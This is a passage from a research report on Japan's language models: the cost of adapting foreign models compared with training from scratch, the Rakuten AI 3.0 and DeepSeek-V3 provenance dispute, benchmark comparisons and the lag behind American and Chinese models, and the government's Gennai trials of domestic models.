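| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 |
| From scratch, with as much text as Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 580,000 |
| From scratch, with as much text as LLM-jp-4's pretraining | 10.5 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 million |

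At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the three runs would cost about $90,000, $1.75 million and $9.2 million, excluding staff, data, trial runs and post-training.

Adapting an existing model takes so much less computation than training one from scratch that more companies can take part in model development. ONESTRUCTION, a construction software company in GENIAC's fourth cycle, plans to adapt an open-weight model with 30 billion to 80 billion tokens of laws, specifications and building designs. If it chose a dense model with 30 billion parameters, training on 80 billion tokens would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 64 GPUs. Training the same model from scratch on those GPUs would take far longer than the six months a GENIAC project normally lasts.

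### Fujitsu's agreement with Cohere

Fujitsu's Takane is built on Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, with further training in Japanese. Fujitsu announced a partnership with Cohere in July 2024, invested in the company, and launched Takane that September. It sells Takane to companies that want to run a model in a private environment. Cohere had published the weights of Command R+ for non-commercial use only, so Fujitsu could not sell a model built on them without an agreement with Cohere.

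This kind of contract gives Fujitsu engineering help and a say in future development, which a company does not get by downloading Qwen. It also makes Fujitsu dependent on one supplier's success and on terms that are not public.

Fujitsu also adapted an existing model in GENIAC's first cycle. It wanted one model to turn documents into a network of facts and another to reason over that network, for work in law, finance and medicine. It planned to pick a base model with between 7 billion and 46.7 billion parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has exactly 46.7 billion, so it was probably one of the candidates.

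### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

Rakuten, the online shopping and telecommunications group, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) said it developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own data, engineering and research. It did not name a base model in the announcement or in the description it published with the weights.

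Developers soon looked at the configuration file, which lists a model's design so that software can load it. The file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3", and the number of layers (61) and the width of each also matched DeepSeek-V3, according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). The site is hostile to Rakuten and gets some details wrong, but other evidence supports it on this point:

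- The description that Rakuten published with the weights gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek-V3 has the same numbers.
- In December, Rakuten (2025) had described three dense layers, eight experts per token and one expert that is always active, which is also DeepSeek-V3's arrangement.
- A compressed copy from an account whose name suggests a Rakuten employee, rakuten-junliu, in *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, openly lists a "DeepSeek-V3 architecture".

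This evidence proves that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but not that it started from DeepSeek's weights. A developer can copy a design and train it from scratch, as LLM-jp did with Qwen3's. But Rakuten is very unlikely to have done so. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate, more than any of NII's runs. That training would have taken about six months on 512 H100s, and Rakuten unveiled its model five months after joining GENIAC in July 2025.

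Rakuten also added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after the criticism began, King of Computer Media reports. Both models' weights are public, so comparing them would settle whether Rakuten adapted DeepSeek's model. An adapted model's weights stay close to the original's, whereas models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights.

The licence dispute is less clear because it depends on which version of DeepSeek's V3 Rakuten used. Critics accused Rakuten of replacing DeepSeek's MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays, with the Apache 2.0 licence. But DeepSeek released the first V3 weights under its own licence agreement (2023), which restricts some uses and requires developers to pass those restrictions on. It put later versions under the MIT licence. If Rakuten used a later version, it left out a copyright notice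 and then corrected the mistake, but if it used the first, it had no right to offer the model without the restrictions.

Rakuten was more open in 2024, when it named Mistral as the base of its 7-billion-parameter model. The omission in 2026 also makes it difficult to judge what the public money bought. Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 8.88 on Japanese MT-Bench in December, against 8.67 for GPT-4o, but Rakuten did not include DeepSeek-V3 in the comparison. Without that score, it is unclear how much of the result came from Rakuten's training rather than from DeepSeek-V3.

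### GENIAC projects that start from Qwen

Several developers in GENIAC's fourth cycle name the foreign model they are building on. Asilla, which makes security-camera software, is adapting Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to recognise falls, fights and other unusual events. It has 8 million recordings of such events and plans to turn them into about 1.5 million questions and answers. It will continue the pretraining of two models in two stages. The 4-billion-parameter model will run on a local server and react immediately, while the 27-billion-parameter model will analyse recordings in the cloud.

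Mercari is also building its shopping search model on Qwen3.5. Neither company needs a general model of its own, because their advantage is data that Alibaba does not have.

More experienced Japanese developers also build on foreign models. Stockmark had trained its own 100-billion-parameter model, but it based the document-reading model it released in July 2026 on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

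### Sensible economy or lasting dependence?

Two months after the dispute, Rakuten's founder, Hiroshi Mikitani, told a government panel that Japan needs domestic AI to avoid becoming an "AI colony", but would fall behind if it insisted on making everything itself (Mikitani, 2026, *AIの導入・活用の徹底的な強化に向けた意見*). He asked the state to keep funding models built on foreign open ones, provided they posed no security problem, and to use them in government. Rakuten would benefit from both policies, but the cost figures support his argument, since Japan could adapt dozens of models to particular industries for the price of training one large model from scratch.

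Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese research company, sees a similar opportunity in *AIモデルのコモディティ化は進むのか* (2026). Tanabe expects companies to compete less on the model and more on how well they use it if good open-weight models keep appearing. Japanese companies could then profit from their records and their knowledge of factories, hospitals and banks.

Other governments have also turned to foreign models, sometimes after trying to train their own from scratch. The Saudi state company HUMAIN released a model trained from scratch in August 2025. A year later it presented its new flagship as "100% Saudi", then had to explain that the model was built on one from the Chinese company MiniMax. Miao (2026) adds in *中国模型，全球底座* that Singapore's national project has switched to Qwen and that at least three of the five finalists in South Korea's sovereign AI programme used Chinese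 models.

Tanabe also warns that relying on adapting foreign models is risky, because companies or governments may change the terms of release for commercial or security reasons. She recommends that Japanese companies keep several models ready and that the state maintain the ability to develop its own. Such a change is already under way at DeepSeek, which in early December 2026 published conditions for future releases that include restrictions on opening the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

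Such restrictions would first affect projects like Sakana AI's, which need a base model close to the best in the world. Asilla could keep using its copy of Qwen3.5 to detect falls for years.

Companies can also adapt a Japanese model. Spectee, which monitors disasters for local governments and companies, is using its GENIAC grant to train Preferred Networks' PLaMo on about ten years of its own disaster data. This gives Spectee most of the savings of adaptation while using a model from a Tokyo developer. Spectee's project is the only fourth-cycle project in NEDO's summary that is listed as using another Japanese company's model as its base.

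## How close did Japanese models come to American and Chinese models?

Japanese models trained from scratch match or outperform foreign models of similar size at holding a conversation in Japanese and answering questions about Japan. They are clearly weaker at hard mathematics and science, and roughly two years behind the best American models. Most of the evidence comes from NII's LLM-jp-4 series, because outside tests rarely include the main products of SoftBank, NEC and NTT.

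### What the leaderboards measure

The Swallow Project, which adapts foreign models to Japanese, also runs a public leaderboard. It is a competitor as well as a judge, but it tests every model with the same software and publishes that software. Since May 2026 the Japanese part has consisted of these tests:

| Test | What the model does | How the project scores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JamC-QA | Answers questions about Japan | Share correct |
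| WMT20 | Translates news between Japanese and English | BLEU, the overlap with a human translation |
| M-IFEval-Ja | Obeys checkable instructions, such as "use only hiragana" | Share obeyed |
| MMLU-ProX | Answers university-level exam questions in many subjects | Share correct |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | Share correct |
| PolyMath | Solves difficult mathematics problems | Share correct |
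| JHumanEval | Writes short programs from Japanese descriptions | Share that run correctly |

Every score lies between 0 and 1. There is a similar set of tests in English. The project reports MT-Bench separately, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge.

Test scores depend heavily on how the questions are asked. The Swallow Project used to show models a few worked examples and ask for only the answer. According to its *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*, this suited older models but penalised those that reason first, and it understated the performance of one small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by up to 30 points. Since August 2025, the project has let models reason at length and graded only their final answers.

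Averages from different dates cannot be compared. In August 2025, GPT-5 led the Japanese tests with an average of 0.891, and the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, averaged 0.823. Six months later, the project's own 120-billion-parameter model averaged 0.642, the best result for an open model of that size or smaller. This average was lower because the project had changed the tests and added translation, where even good models get low BLEU scores.

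The leaderboard's biggest omission is Japan's commercial models, such as NEC's cotomi, NTT's tsuzumi 2, SoftBank's Sarashina mini and the commercial version of PLaMo. It also does not test models on long office documents or as agents that use tools to work through a task.

Weights & Biases, an American company that sells software to AI developers, runs the Nejumi leaderboard, which covers more of what a business might want. *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4*, from September 2025, has one group of scores for general ability and another for "alignment", which includes bias, toxicity, truthfulness and how well users can control the model. General ability now includes coding, abstract reasoning and function calling (the use of outside tools). The company added harder tests because good models were getting nearly full marks on the old ones. The leaderboard ranks models by a single total, so a cautious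 model with mediocre reasoning can finish near a more capable but less careful one, and buyers can tell them apart only by the separate scores.

### The best Japanese models beside the best foreign ones

No single test covers every important Japanese model, so the table below shows each model in the comparison where it did well against named foreign models. Scores are comparable within a row but not between tests. The last column gives the highest score under the same settings published by early December 2026, if one exists.

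| Model | Date | Parameters | Test | Score | Leading American model tested | Leading Chinese model tested | Best by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained from scratch** | | | | | | | |
| PLaMo-100B | 2024 | 100 billion | Jaster | 0.738 | 0.722 (GPT-4) | – | – |
| cotomi Pro v2 | Late 2024 | Unpublished | Japanese MT-Bench, NEC's ranking | 9th of 23 | 1st (GPT-4o) | 4th (Qwen2.5 72B) | – |
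| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | April 2026 | 32 billion (3.8 billion active) | Japanese MT-Bench, NII's version | 7.82 | 8.98 (GPT-5.4) | 7.14 (Qwen3-8B) | 8.98 (GPT-5.4) |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 2026 | 33 billion | Japanese MT-Bench, NII's version | 8.00 | 8.98 (GPT-5.4) | 7.14 (Qwen3-8B) | 8.98 (GPT-5.4) |
| **Adapted from foreign models** | | | | | | | |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | December 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | Japanese MT-Bench, Rakuten's test | 8.88 | 8.67 (GPT-4o) | – | – |
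| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | February 2026 | 33 billion | Japanese MT-Bench, Swallow's version | 0.894 | 0.906 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.916 (Qwen3-Next-80B) | – |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | February 2026 | 120 billion (5.1 billion active) | Japanese MT-Bench, Swallow's version | 0.916 | 0.906 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.916 (Qwen3-Next-80B) | – |

The Japanese model's own developer reported the scores in every row. PLaMo-100B narrowly beat GPT-4 but did slightly worse than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on Japanese MT-Bench, so the choice of test matters a lot.

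LLM-jp's published scores for GPT-5.4 give the clearest measure of the gap with the leading models. On MT-Bench, the 33-billion-parameter model is about one point behind. The gap is about the same on LLM-jp's test of human-written instructions, where GPT-5.4 scored 4.82 and the Japanese model 3.79, but that test has a much shorter scale. GPT-5.4 also led the Japanese safety test, by 4.43 to 3.79. OpenAI and its rivals have released stronger models since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so the gap was probably wider by December.

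The two Swallow models appear to have caught up completely, but by then the test could no longer separate the best models, as the Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) acknowledges. In August 2025, even gpt-oss-20b, a small, free OpenAI model, had beaten GPT-5 on Japanese MT-Bench. On its wider set of Japanese tests, the project described its 120-billion-parameter model as comparable to GPT-5 mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's 2025 flagship.

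No Japanese model is near the top of Artificial Analysis' *Japanese Language*, an independent 2026 ranking of models by how well they reason in Japanese. The top five all came from Google and Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with a score of 94, and the next three scored 93. Japan's best models therefore have to compete with foreign models that already work very well in Japanese.

### Models of the same size

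A 32-billion-parameter model should not be expected to match GPT-5.4. Third-intelligence made a fairer comparison when it tested its own version of LLM-jp-4. It used the Swallow Project's software to test the original LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B and three foreign models, with GPT-4.1 judging the conversations. These four models each have 20 to 32 billion parameters, of which 3 to 4 billion are active.

| Test | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) |
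| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese quiz questions (JEMHopQA) | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.233 | 0.560 |
| Conversation in Japanese (MT-Bench) | 0.927 | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.869 |
| Conversation in English (MT-Bench) | 0.922 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| University-level exams in Japanese | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.574 | 0.755 |
| University-level exams in English | 0.696 | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.804 |
| Mathematics in Japanese | 0.869 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.970 |
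| Science in English (GPQA Diamond) | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Competition mathematics in English (AIME) | 0.383 | 0.567 | 0.367 | 0.883 |

Third-intelligence ran the foreign models through an online service whose providers may have compressed them to save memory. The uncompressed models could score a little higher, which would increase their lead in mathematics and reduce LLM-jp-4's lead in Japanese.

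#### Knowledge of Japan and Japanese style

LLM-jp-4 won the quiz by a wide margin. The software scores each answer by how many characters it shares with the correct one, so a nearly correct name earns partial credit. In Japanese conversation, LLM-jp-4 did especially well at role play (0.934) and writing (0.910); the best score among the other models was 0.872 in both. It had no such advantage in English, so the extra Japanese text in its training is probably the reason.

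A developer can get some of the same benefit by adapting a foreign model. The Swallow Project trained gpt-oss-20b on another 400 billion tokens, nearly half of them from Japanese web pages, and its score on JamC-QA rose by 13 points. The larger gpt-oss-120b gained 11.4 points. Size also makes up for some of the missing Japanese training text. In August 2025 the unadapted gpt-oss-120b scored 0.635 on JamC-QA, almost the same as LLM-jp-4 scored in Third-intelligence's later test.

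When the exam questions were in Japanese instead of English, LLM-jp-4 lost 2 points, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 each lost almost 5, and Nemotron lost more than 14. Nemotron scored higher than LLM-jp-4 in English but much lower in Japanese. Nvidia can fix this kind of weakness, and in February 2026 it released a Japanese version of an older Nemotron Nano with 8.9 billion parameters, close to the size of LLM-jp-4 8B. Japanese developers therefore cannot assume that foreign companies will keep neglecting Japanese in small models.

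These exams are translations of an English test, so they barely test knowledge of Japanese institutions. LLM-jp-4's score of 0.347 in law, for instance, does not measure how well it knows Japanese law.

#### Mathematics and science

Third-intelligence tested the models on two years of AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Of the 60 problems, LLM-jp-4 solved 23, gpt-oss-20b solved 34 and Qwen3 solved 53. This was the largest difference between LLM-jp-4 and Qwen3, but it didn't show up in the conversation benchmark Japanese MT-Bench, where LLM-jp-4 scored 0.98 on the mathematics questions and beat Qwen3.

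An older Japanese model also scored poorly on a real school exam. Takami, Sekine and Miyao turned past papers of Japan's national university entrance exam into a test for models small enough to run on a school's own machines. On the 2009 chemistry paper, LLM-jp-3 13B scored 17.9%, Google's Gemma 3 12B 39.3% and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 32.1%, according to slides from NII (2025). The paper's 25 questions are a small sample, but LLM-jp-3 scored less than half as much as Gemma despite having more Japanese in its training.

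Knowing Japanese gives a model little help with reasoning problems. The Swallow Project found in 2025 that leading models solved mathematics and science problems equally well in Japanese and English. *JOR-Bench* (2026) gives similar results for planning and scheduling problems that a model has to turn into a program. Averaged over seven models, accuracy in the two languages was within about two points on each of its five collections of problems.

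#### Translation

The most demanding public test of translation comes from Shisa.AI, a Tokyo company that also enters its own models. In *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a judging model compares each translation with those of a fixed group of other models, and the results become a score out of 10. These are the scores for Japanese to English:

| Model | Score | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 9.98 | 97.4% |
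| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9.93 | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 9.92 | 92.6% |
| chotto (Shisa.AI) | 9.79 | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 9.65 | 82.4% |
| Shisa V2.1 Qwen3 8B, adapted in Japan | 9.02 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 7.94 | 64.6% |
| Flux's Japanese version of Qwen2.5 32B | 7.75 | 62.2% |
| CyberAgent's Japanese version of Mistral Nemo | 2.91 | 38.8% |

Google's general model outscored Shisa.AI's own model, even though Shisa.AI designed the test. Adaptation still helped small models, and Shisa.AI raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by more than a point. The two lowest-scoring models are Japanese versions of older foreign models, and newer base models scored higher without any special training in Japanese.

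Preferred Networks makes the strongest claim for a model trained from scratch, saying that PLaMo 3 Translate beats GPT-6 Astra at translation. If an independent test confirmed this, translation would be the only field in which a Japanese developer had matched the best foreign models of late 2026.

#### Coding and agent work

Small models now do about equally well on short programming exercises. LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron all scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on the coding questions in Japanese MT-Bench.

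The ability to solve longer and more practical problems is harder to carry over to an adapted model. *JOR-Bench* compared Qwen3 with its Swallow versions at equal size. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 led on average by 13.7 points in English and 7.4 in Japanese. At 8 billion, it led by 18.7 points in English and 23.5 in Japanese, so the extra Japanese training did not help even with questions in Japanese. The 32-billion-parameter Swallow model scored higher than Qwen3 on one collection of hard problems, by 25.6 points in Japanese. On another collection, which model scored higher depended on the programming library they had to use. This suggests that some of the difference comes from familiarity with a particular tool rather than from reasoning.

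Agent work may be where Japanese models are furthest behind, though direct comparisons are lacking. LLM-jp-4 could not call tools when NII released it, so most agent tests could not have been run on it. Chinese developers were by then competing for first place. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web interfaces in July 2026.

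### How many months behind?

One way to measure a Japanese model's lag is to find when a foreign model first reached the same score. Testers often compared the Japanese model with only one or two older foreign models, which gives a limit on the lag instead of an exact figure. For example, a Japanese model is at most about two years behind if it beats the best foreign model from two years earlier, and more than two years behind if it loses.

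| Japanese model | Test | Foreign model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (December 2024) | NII's Japanese tests | Beat GPT-3.5 (first released November 2022) | At most 25 months |
| LLM-jp-3.1 8x13B (May 2025) | Japanese conversation | Beat GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | At most 23 months |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (April 2026) | Japanese MT-Bench | Beat GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | At most 20 months |
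| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (April 2026) | Instructions written by people | Lost to GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | More than 20 months |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (April 2026) | GPQA Diamond | About equal to Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | About 25 months |

The last row is less exact because it combines Third-intelligence's score of 49% with the 50.4% that Anthropic reported for its own model in 2024. The May 2025 result comes from NII and may overstate the Japanese model's ability. The Swallow Project noted that its evaluation of smaller models in the same series was "in-domain", which usually means that the training examples resembled the test.

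On conversation, the limit fell from 23 months to 20 between May 2025 and April 2026. This may be a real improvement, but it is small, and the test exaggerates it because it is easy. Once the best models are near full marks, a follower can close the gap without matching their other abilities. There are too few comparable scores from 2023 to measure a lag for that year. The nearest is for NTT's first tsuzumi, which beat GPT-3.5 on questions about Japan and went on sale in March 2024, 16 months after GPT-3.5 appeared. Overall, Japanese models trained from scratch seem to have stayed one and a half to two years behind, or slightly more, depending on the task.

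The lag has been longer for new kinds of ability. OpenAI let developers connect its models to tools in June 2023, and NII added this ability to its models in September 2026, 39 months later. NEC was quicker, with an agent model in July 2025. OpenAI showed in September 2024 how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, but NII had not released a model trained that way by early December 2026.

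Chinese models have followed American ones more closely than Japanese models have. Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Japanese company that downloads the best open model is therefore usually getting one much closer to the frontier in ability than the best model trained from scratch in Japan.

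Adapting an existing model skips most of the training but can still take months, so the original may have been replaced by the time the adapted version comes out. The Swallow Project released its versions of Qwen3 on 20 February 2026, almost ten months after Alibaba released Qwen3 and four days after the first Qwen3.5 models came out. Its versions of gpt-oss came out six and a half months after the originals.

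### Why the gap exists

#### Computing power

The usual rule gives estimates of training compute for several models. The figures below use 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1, 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and the 36 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen3. OpenAI has not published the number of training tokens for gpt-oss-20b, but it said gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors and gpt-oss-20b almost ten times fewer.

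| Model | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (December 2024) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (April 2026) | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (April 2025) | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | About 3 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (April 2026) | 2.7 × 10²³ |

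Computing power explains much of why Japan has no model at the very top. Meta used about 16 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B as NII used for its largest model five months later. Alibaba used roughly three times as much as NII on models of the same size.

But two comparisons show that computing cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek and NII released their large models in the same month, and DeepSeek had used only 1.5 times as much computing. Yet DeepSeek's model was competitive with GPT-4o, while NII was comparing its own with GPT-3.5. DeepSeek had used its computing to train a mixture-of-experts model on seven times as much text. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing as LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B but solved 11 more of the 60 AIME problems. OpenAI can, however, use its much larger models to prepare training material for a small one, an advantage that the computing figure doesn't include.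 Preferred Networks got a similar benefit on a smaller scale with PLaMo 2.

#### Data

The shortage of Japanese text does not seem to explain the gap with American and Chinese models. Japanese made up only about 0.7 trillion of the 19.5 trillion tokens that NII (2026) collected for LLM-jp-4, but the model is strongest in the tasks that depend on Japanese text and weakest in mathematics and science, which a model can learn from English.

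NII's own experiments point to a different shortage. Partway through training, Liu and colleagues tried five changes to the training text on an 8-billion-parameter model:

- a newer collection of program code
- less ordinary English web text
- a large collection of rewritten English web pages about mathematics
- paired Japanese and English sentences
- Japanese PDF documents

Only the mathematics pages clearly improved scores on the Swallow Project's tests, and by only about 0.8 points. No change had a clear effect on NII's Japanese tests. With eight training runs, the experiment could easily have missed modest benefits, so more Japanese text may still help. The results suggest that good explanations and worked solutions were scarcer than Japanese text.

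NII's strict rules on licences also made its work harder. Rebuilding its English web collection without Llama took little computing, since 128 processors scored 24.5 billion pages in a day and a half. The rules were probably a bigger handicap in post-training, where OpenAI's closed models and Claude would be among the best available teacher models.

#### Post-training

The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) separates the effects of each training stage on an 8-billion-parameter model. Continued pretraining supplied most of the model's knowledge of Japan and skill in translation. The project cites an analysis of 35 models, *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), whose findings agree with this. Supervised fine-tuning then mainly improved results on exam questions, science and ordinary mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest science, mathematics and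 programming problems, although the project had used only mathematics problems for that stage.

LLM-jp-4 skipped reinforcement learning and is weak in these same areas. The Swallow Project's work on gpt-oss-20b shows how much a developer can gain at this stage. Its version scored 23.3 points higher on AIME than OpenAI's original, equivalent to solving 14 more problems out of 60. By the usual rule, the continued pretraining took about 9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 3% of what LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B took. Reinforcement learning required additional compute.

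The gain was much smaller when Third-intelligence tried something similar on LLM-jp-4. After more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model solved 26 AIME problems, up from 23, and 109 of the 198 GPQA questions, up from 97. This was a trial by a small company, and a bigger effort might do better. But the Swallow Project also had more to build on, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss for reasoning. Post-training probably explains a large part of the gap between models of equal size, though a developer may also need a stronger base model to get the full benefit.

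#### Engineers

Japan does not seem to lack engineers who can do the work well. The Swallow Project, a university team, started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, published before post-training. Its model beat Alibaba's own post-trained version on most Japanese tests, though not on the English average. The team had the advantage of working ten months later, with newer methods and answers generated by gpt-oss, but it still produced a model of similar quality.

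NII has put off reinforcement learning until LLM-jp-4.2, probably more because it had too few people to do the work than because it lacked the expertise. The LLM-jp-4 report has 17 authors, and at least two of them, Rio Yokota and Taishi Nakamura, also publish with the Swallow Project, which was already using reinforcement learning in February 2026. NII therefore had colleagues who knew the method. METI's first goal for Noetra is to match the open models that Japanese companies commonly use. If the comparison includes mathematics, science and agent work, Noetra will need both a good base model and, from the start, a large post-training team.

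## Who uses Japanese language models?

Most known users of Japanese language models are companies and public bodies. Officials have used Preferred Networks' translation model since December 2025, and in 2026 the Digital Agency arranged to test five general-purpose Japanese models in Gennai, its AI service for civil servants (officially "Government AI GENAI"). Among consumers, ChatGPT was one of the three digital services that generative AI users named most often in a government survey of February 2026.

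### How the government chose five models

The Digital Agency took applications from 2 December 2025 to the end of January 2026. A model had to run on the Government Cloud, a group of commercial cloud services that the state has approved. It also had to be secure enough for "confidentiality level 2" information, which is not secret but could do harm if it leaked. The Digital Agency set several other conditions for developers:

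- supply the model free of charge until March 2027, though the agency considered paying for the cloud servers
- provide test results beside those of leading foreign models, and explain how they limit invented facts, bias and harmful answers
- explain how they keep pirated material out of the training data
- help the agency fit the model into its applications
- let the agency publish part of its evaluation

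A year of free service and engineering help is easier for SoftBank or NEC to afford than for a start-up.

Each applicant then took a live test online. Officials revealed 50 questions on the spot and watched the model answer. Some questions were traps, such as a request for the main provisions of the "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, which does not exist. Another was about what is wrong with restricting ice cream sales because drownings rise when sales do, and a third was about the grammar of 象は鼻が長い ("elephants have long trunks"), a sentence that seems to have two subjects.

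Officials drew a different random set of questions for each company. This made it harder for applicants to prepare, but some models may have had easier questions than others. The agency's account of the selection gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how well the winners did.

Seven models passed in March, and five companies signed contracts in May.

| Model | Supplier | Trained from scratch by a Japanese developer? | On the Japanese cloud service Sakura? |
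| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tsuzumi 2 | NTT Data | Yes | Yes |
| PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Preferred Networks | Yes | Yes |
| Takane 32B | Fujitsu | No, developed with Cohere of Canada | Yes |
| Sarashina3 mini | SoftBank | Yes | Not in the announced plan |
| cotomi v3 | NEC | Yes, according to NEC | Not in the announced plan |

Customer Cloud's model and the Llama-based model from KDDI and ELYZA were the two that passed but did not get contracts, though KDDI got a different contract to help officials start using Gennai.

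Sakura is the only Japanese supplier in the Government Cloud, and this trial is the first time the government has used Sakura there. The other suppliers in November 2025 were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Digital Agency. Sarashina and cotomi may therefore be running on an American company's servers.

### What officials use today

About 100,000 officials could use Gennai by 29 May 2026, and the Digital Agency planned to extend it to about 180,000. The agency says Gennai's chat function offered Amazon's Nova Lite and three versions of Anthropic's Claude in May. The agency has also worked with OpenAI since October 2025, according to its page *Government AI GENAI*.

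PLaMo Translate, the one Japanese model in regular service, translates between Japanese and English. For Chinese, Korean, French, Spanish or German, officials use a separate application that runs on Claude or another model they select.

The government relied on foreign models before Gennai reached most ministries. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) reports that about 90% of government agencies used generative AI by September 2025. A tenth of those agencies used models trained for particular administrative tasks or connected to a document search. The rest used general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic.

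Officials can already enter level 2 information into these foreign models, subject to their own ministry's rules. According to the Digital Agency, the models run inside Japan and the contracts forbid suppliers from training on what officials enter. Keeping level 2 information confidential is therefore a weak reason to switch to a Japanese model.

The risk of losing access to foreign models is a better reason to use Japanese ones. The American order of June 2026 covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not affect the older Claude models in Gennai. A broader order could have removed every model in the chat function. From fiscal 2027, the Digital Agency wants to develop a system that assigns each task to a suitable Japanese or foreign model and can switch to another if a supplier fails or withdraws.

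The first staff survey of Gennai received replies from 6,439 officials in August and September, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). Among those who used Gennai at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied. The agency estimated that users saved an average of 1.83 hours a week.

These results mainly reflect a service built on Claude and Nova, because the Japanese chat models were only beginning their trial. Less than 4% of the 180,000 officials in the programme responded, and people who like a tool may be more willing to answer questions about it. Even so, 31.2% of respondents used Gennai rarely or never, according to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026). At the Digital Agency, about 950 of 1,200 staff tried Gennai within three months of its introduction in 2025.

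### A blind test against Claude and Nova

The agency planned several rounds of blind tests from September to November 2026 in its own offices and several ministries. Gennai shows an official unlabeled answers from different models in random order, and the official picks the better one. This prevents Claude's reputation or a wish to support Japanese industry from influencing the choice.

The number of votes will matter. When two models are about equally popular, the margin of error on the share of votes for one of them is roughly:

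margin ≈ 1 / √(number of votes)

The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 votes and about 5 with 400. Comparing each of three Japanese models with each of three foreign ones requires nine pairings, so a 5-point margin on each would take 3,600 votes in total. As of August, the agency had not published the number of participants, the mix of tasks or its methods for measuring errors and costs, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026).

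Officials' preferences are also an incomplete measure of quality, because a busy official may choose a fluent answer that misstates the law and would notice the mistake only by checking it. eWEEK adds that the agency should separate the models' performance from the cloud's. For instance, Sakura's servers could cause a slow answer from PLaMo.

Some of the models are also out of date. The agency is testing PLaMo 2.0 Prime, although Preferred Networks fully released version 3.0 in June. The Claude models in Gennai are older than Fable 5, so the results will not show how Japanese models compare with the best available in late 2026.

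Gennai's design also reduces one advantage that Japanese models might have, which is their knowledge of Japanese institutions. The agency is collecting more than 18 million pages of official documents for Gennai, including almost 80 years of the government gazette. If a model can look up a rule, it matters less whether it learned the rule in training. The ability to write good Japanese and read long documents carefully will then matter more than knowledge of institutions.

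The agency does not appear to have published results for the Japanese models by early December 2026. It promised a summary in the winter. It planned to open bidding in November for the models it will buy for fiscal 2027, so companies may have to prepare bids before seeing how their rivals did, though the agency promised each developer feedback on its own model.

#### How much business could this bring?

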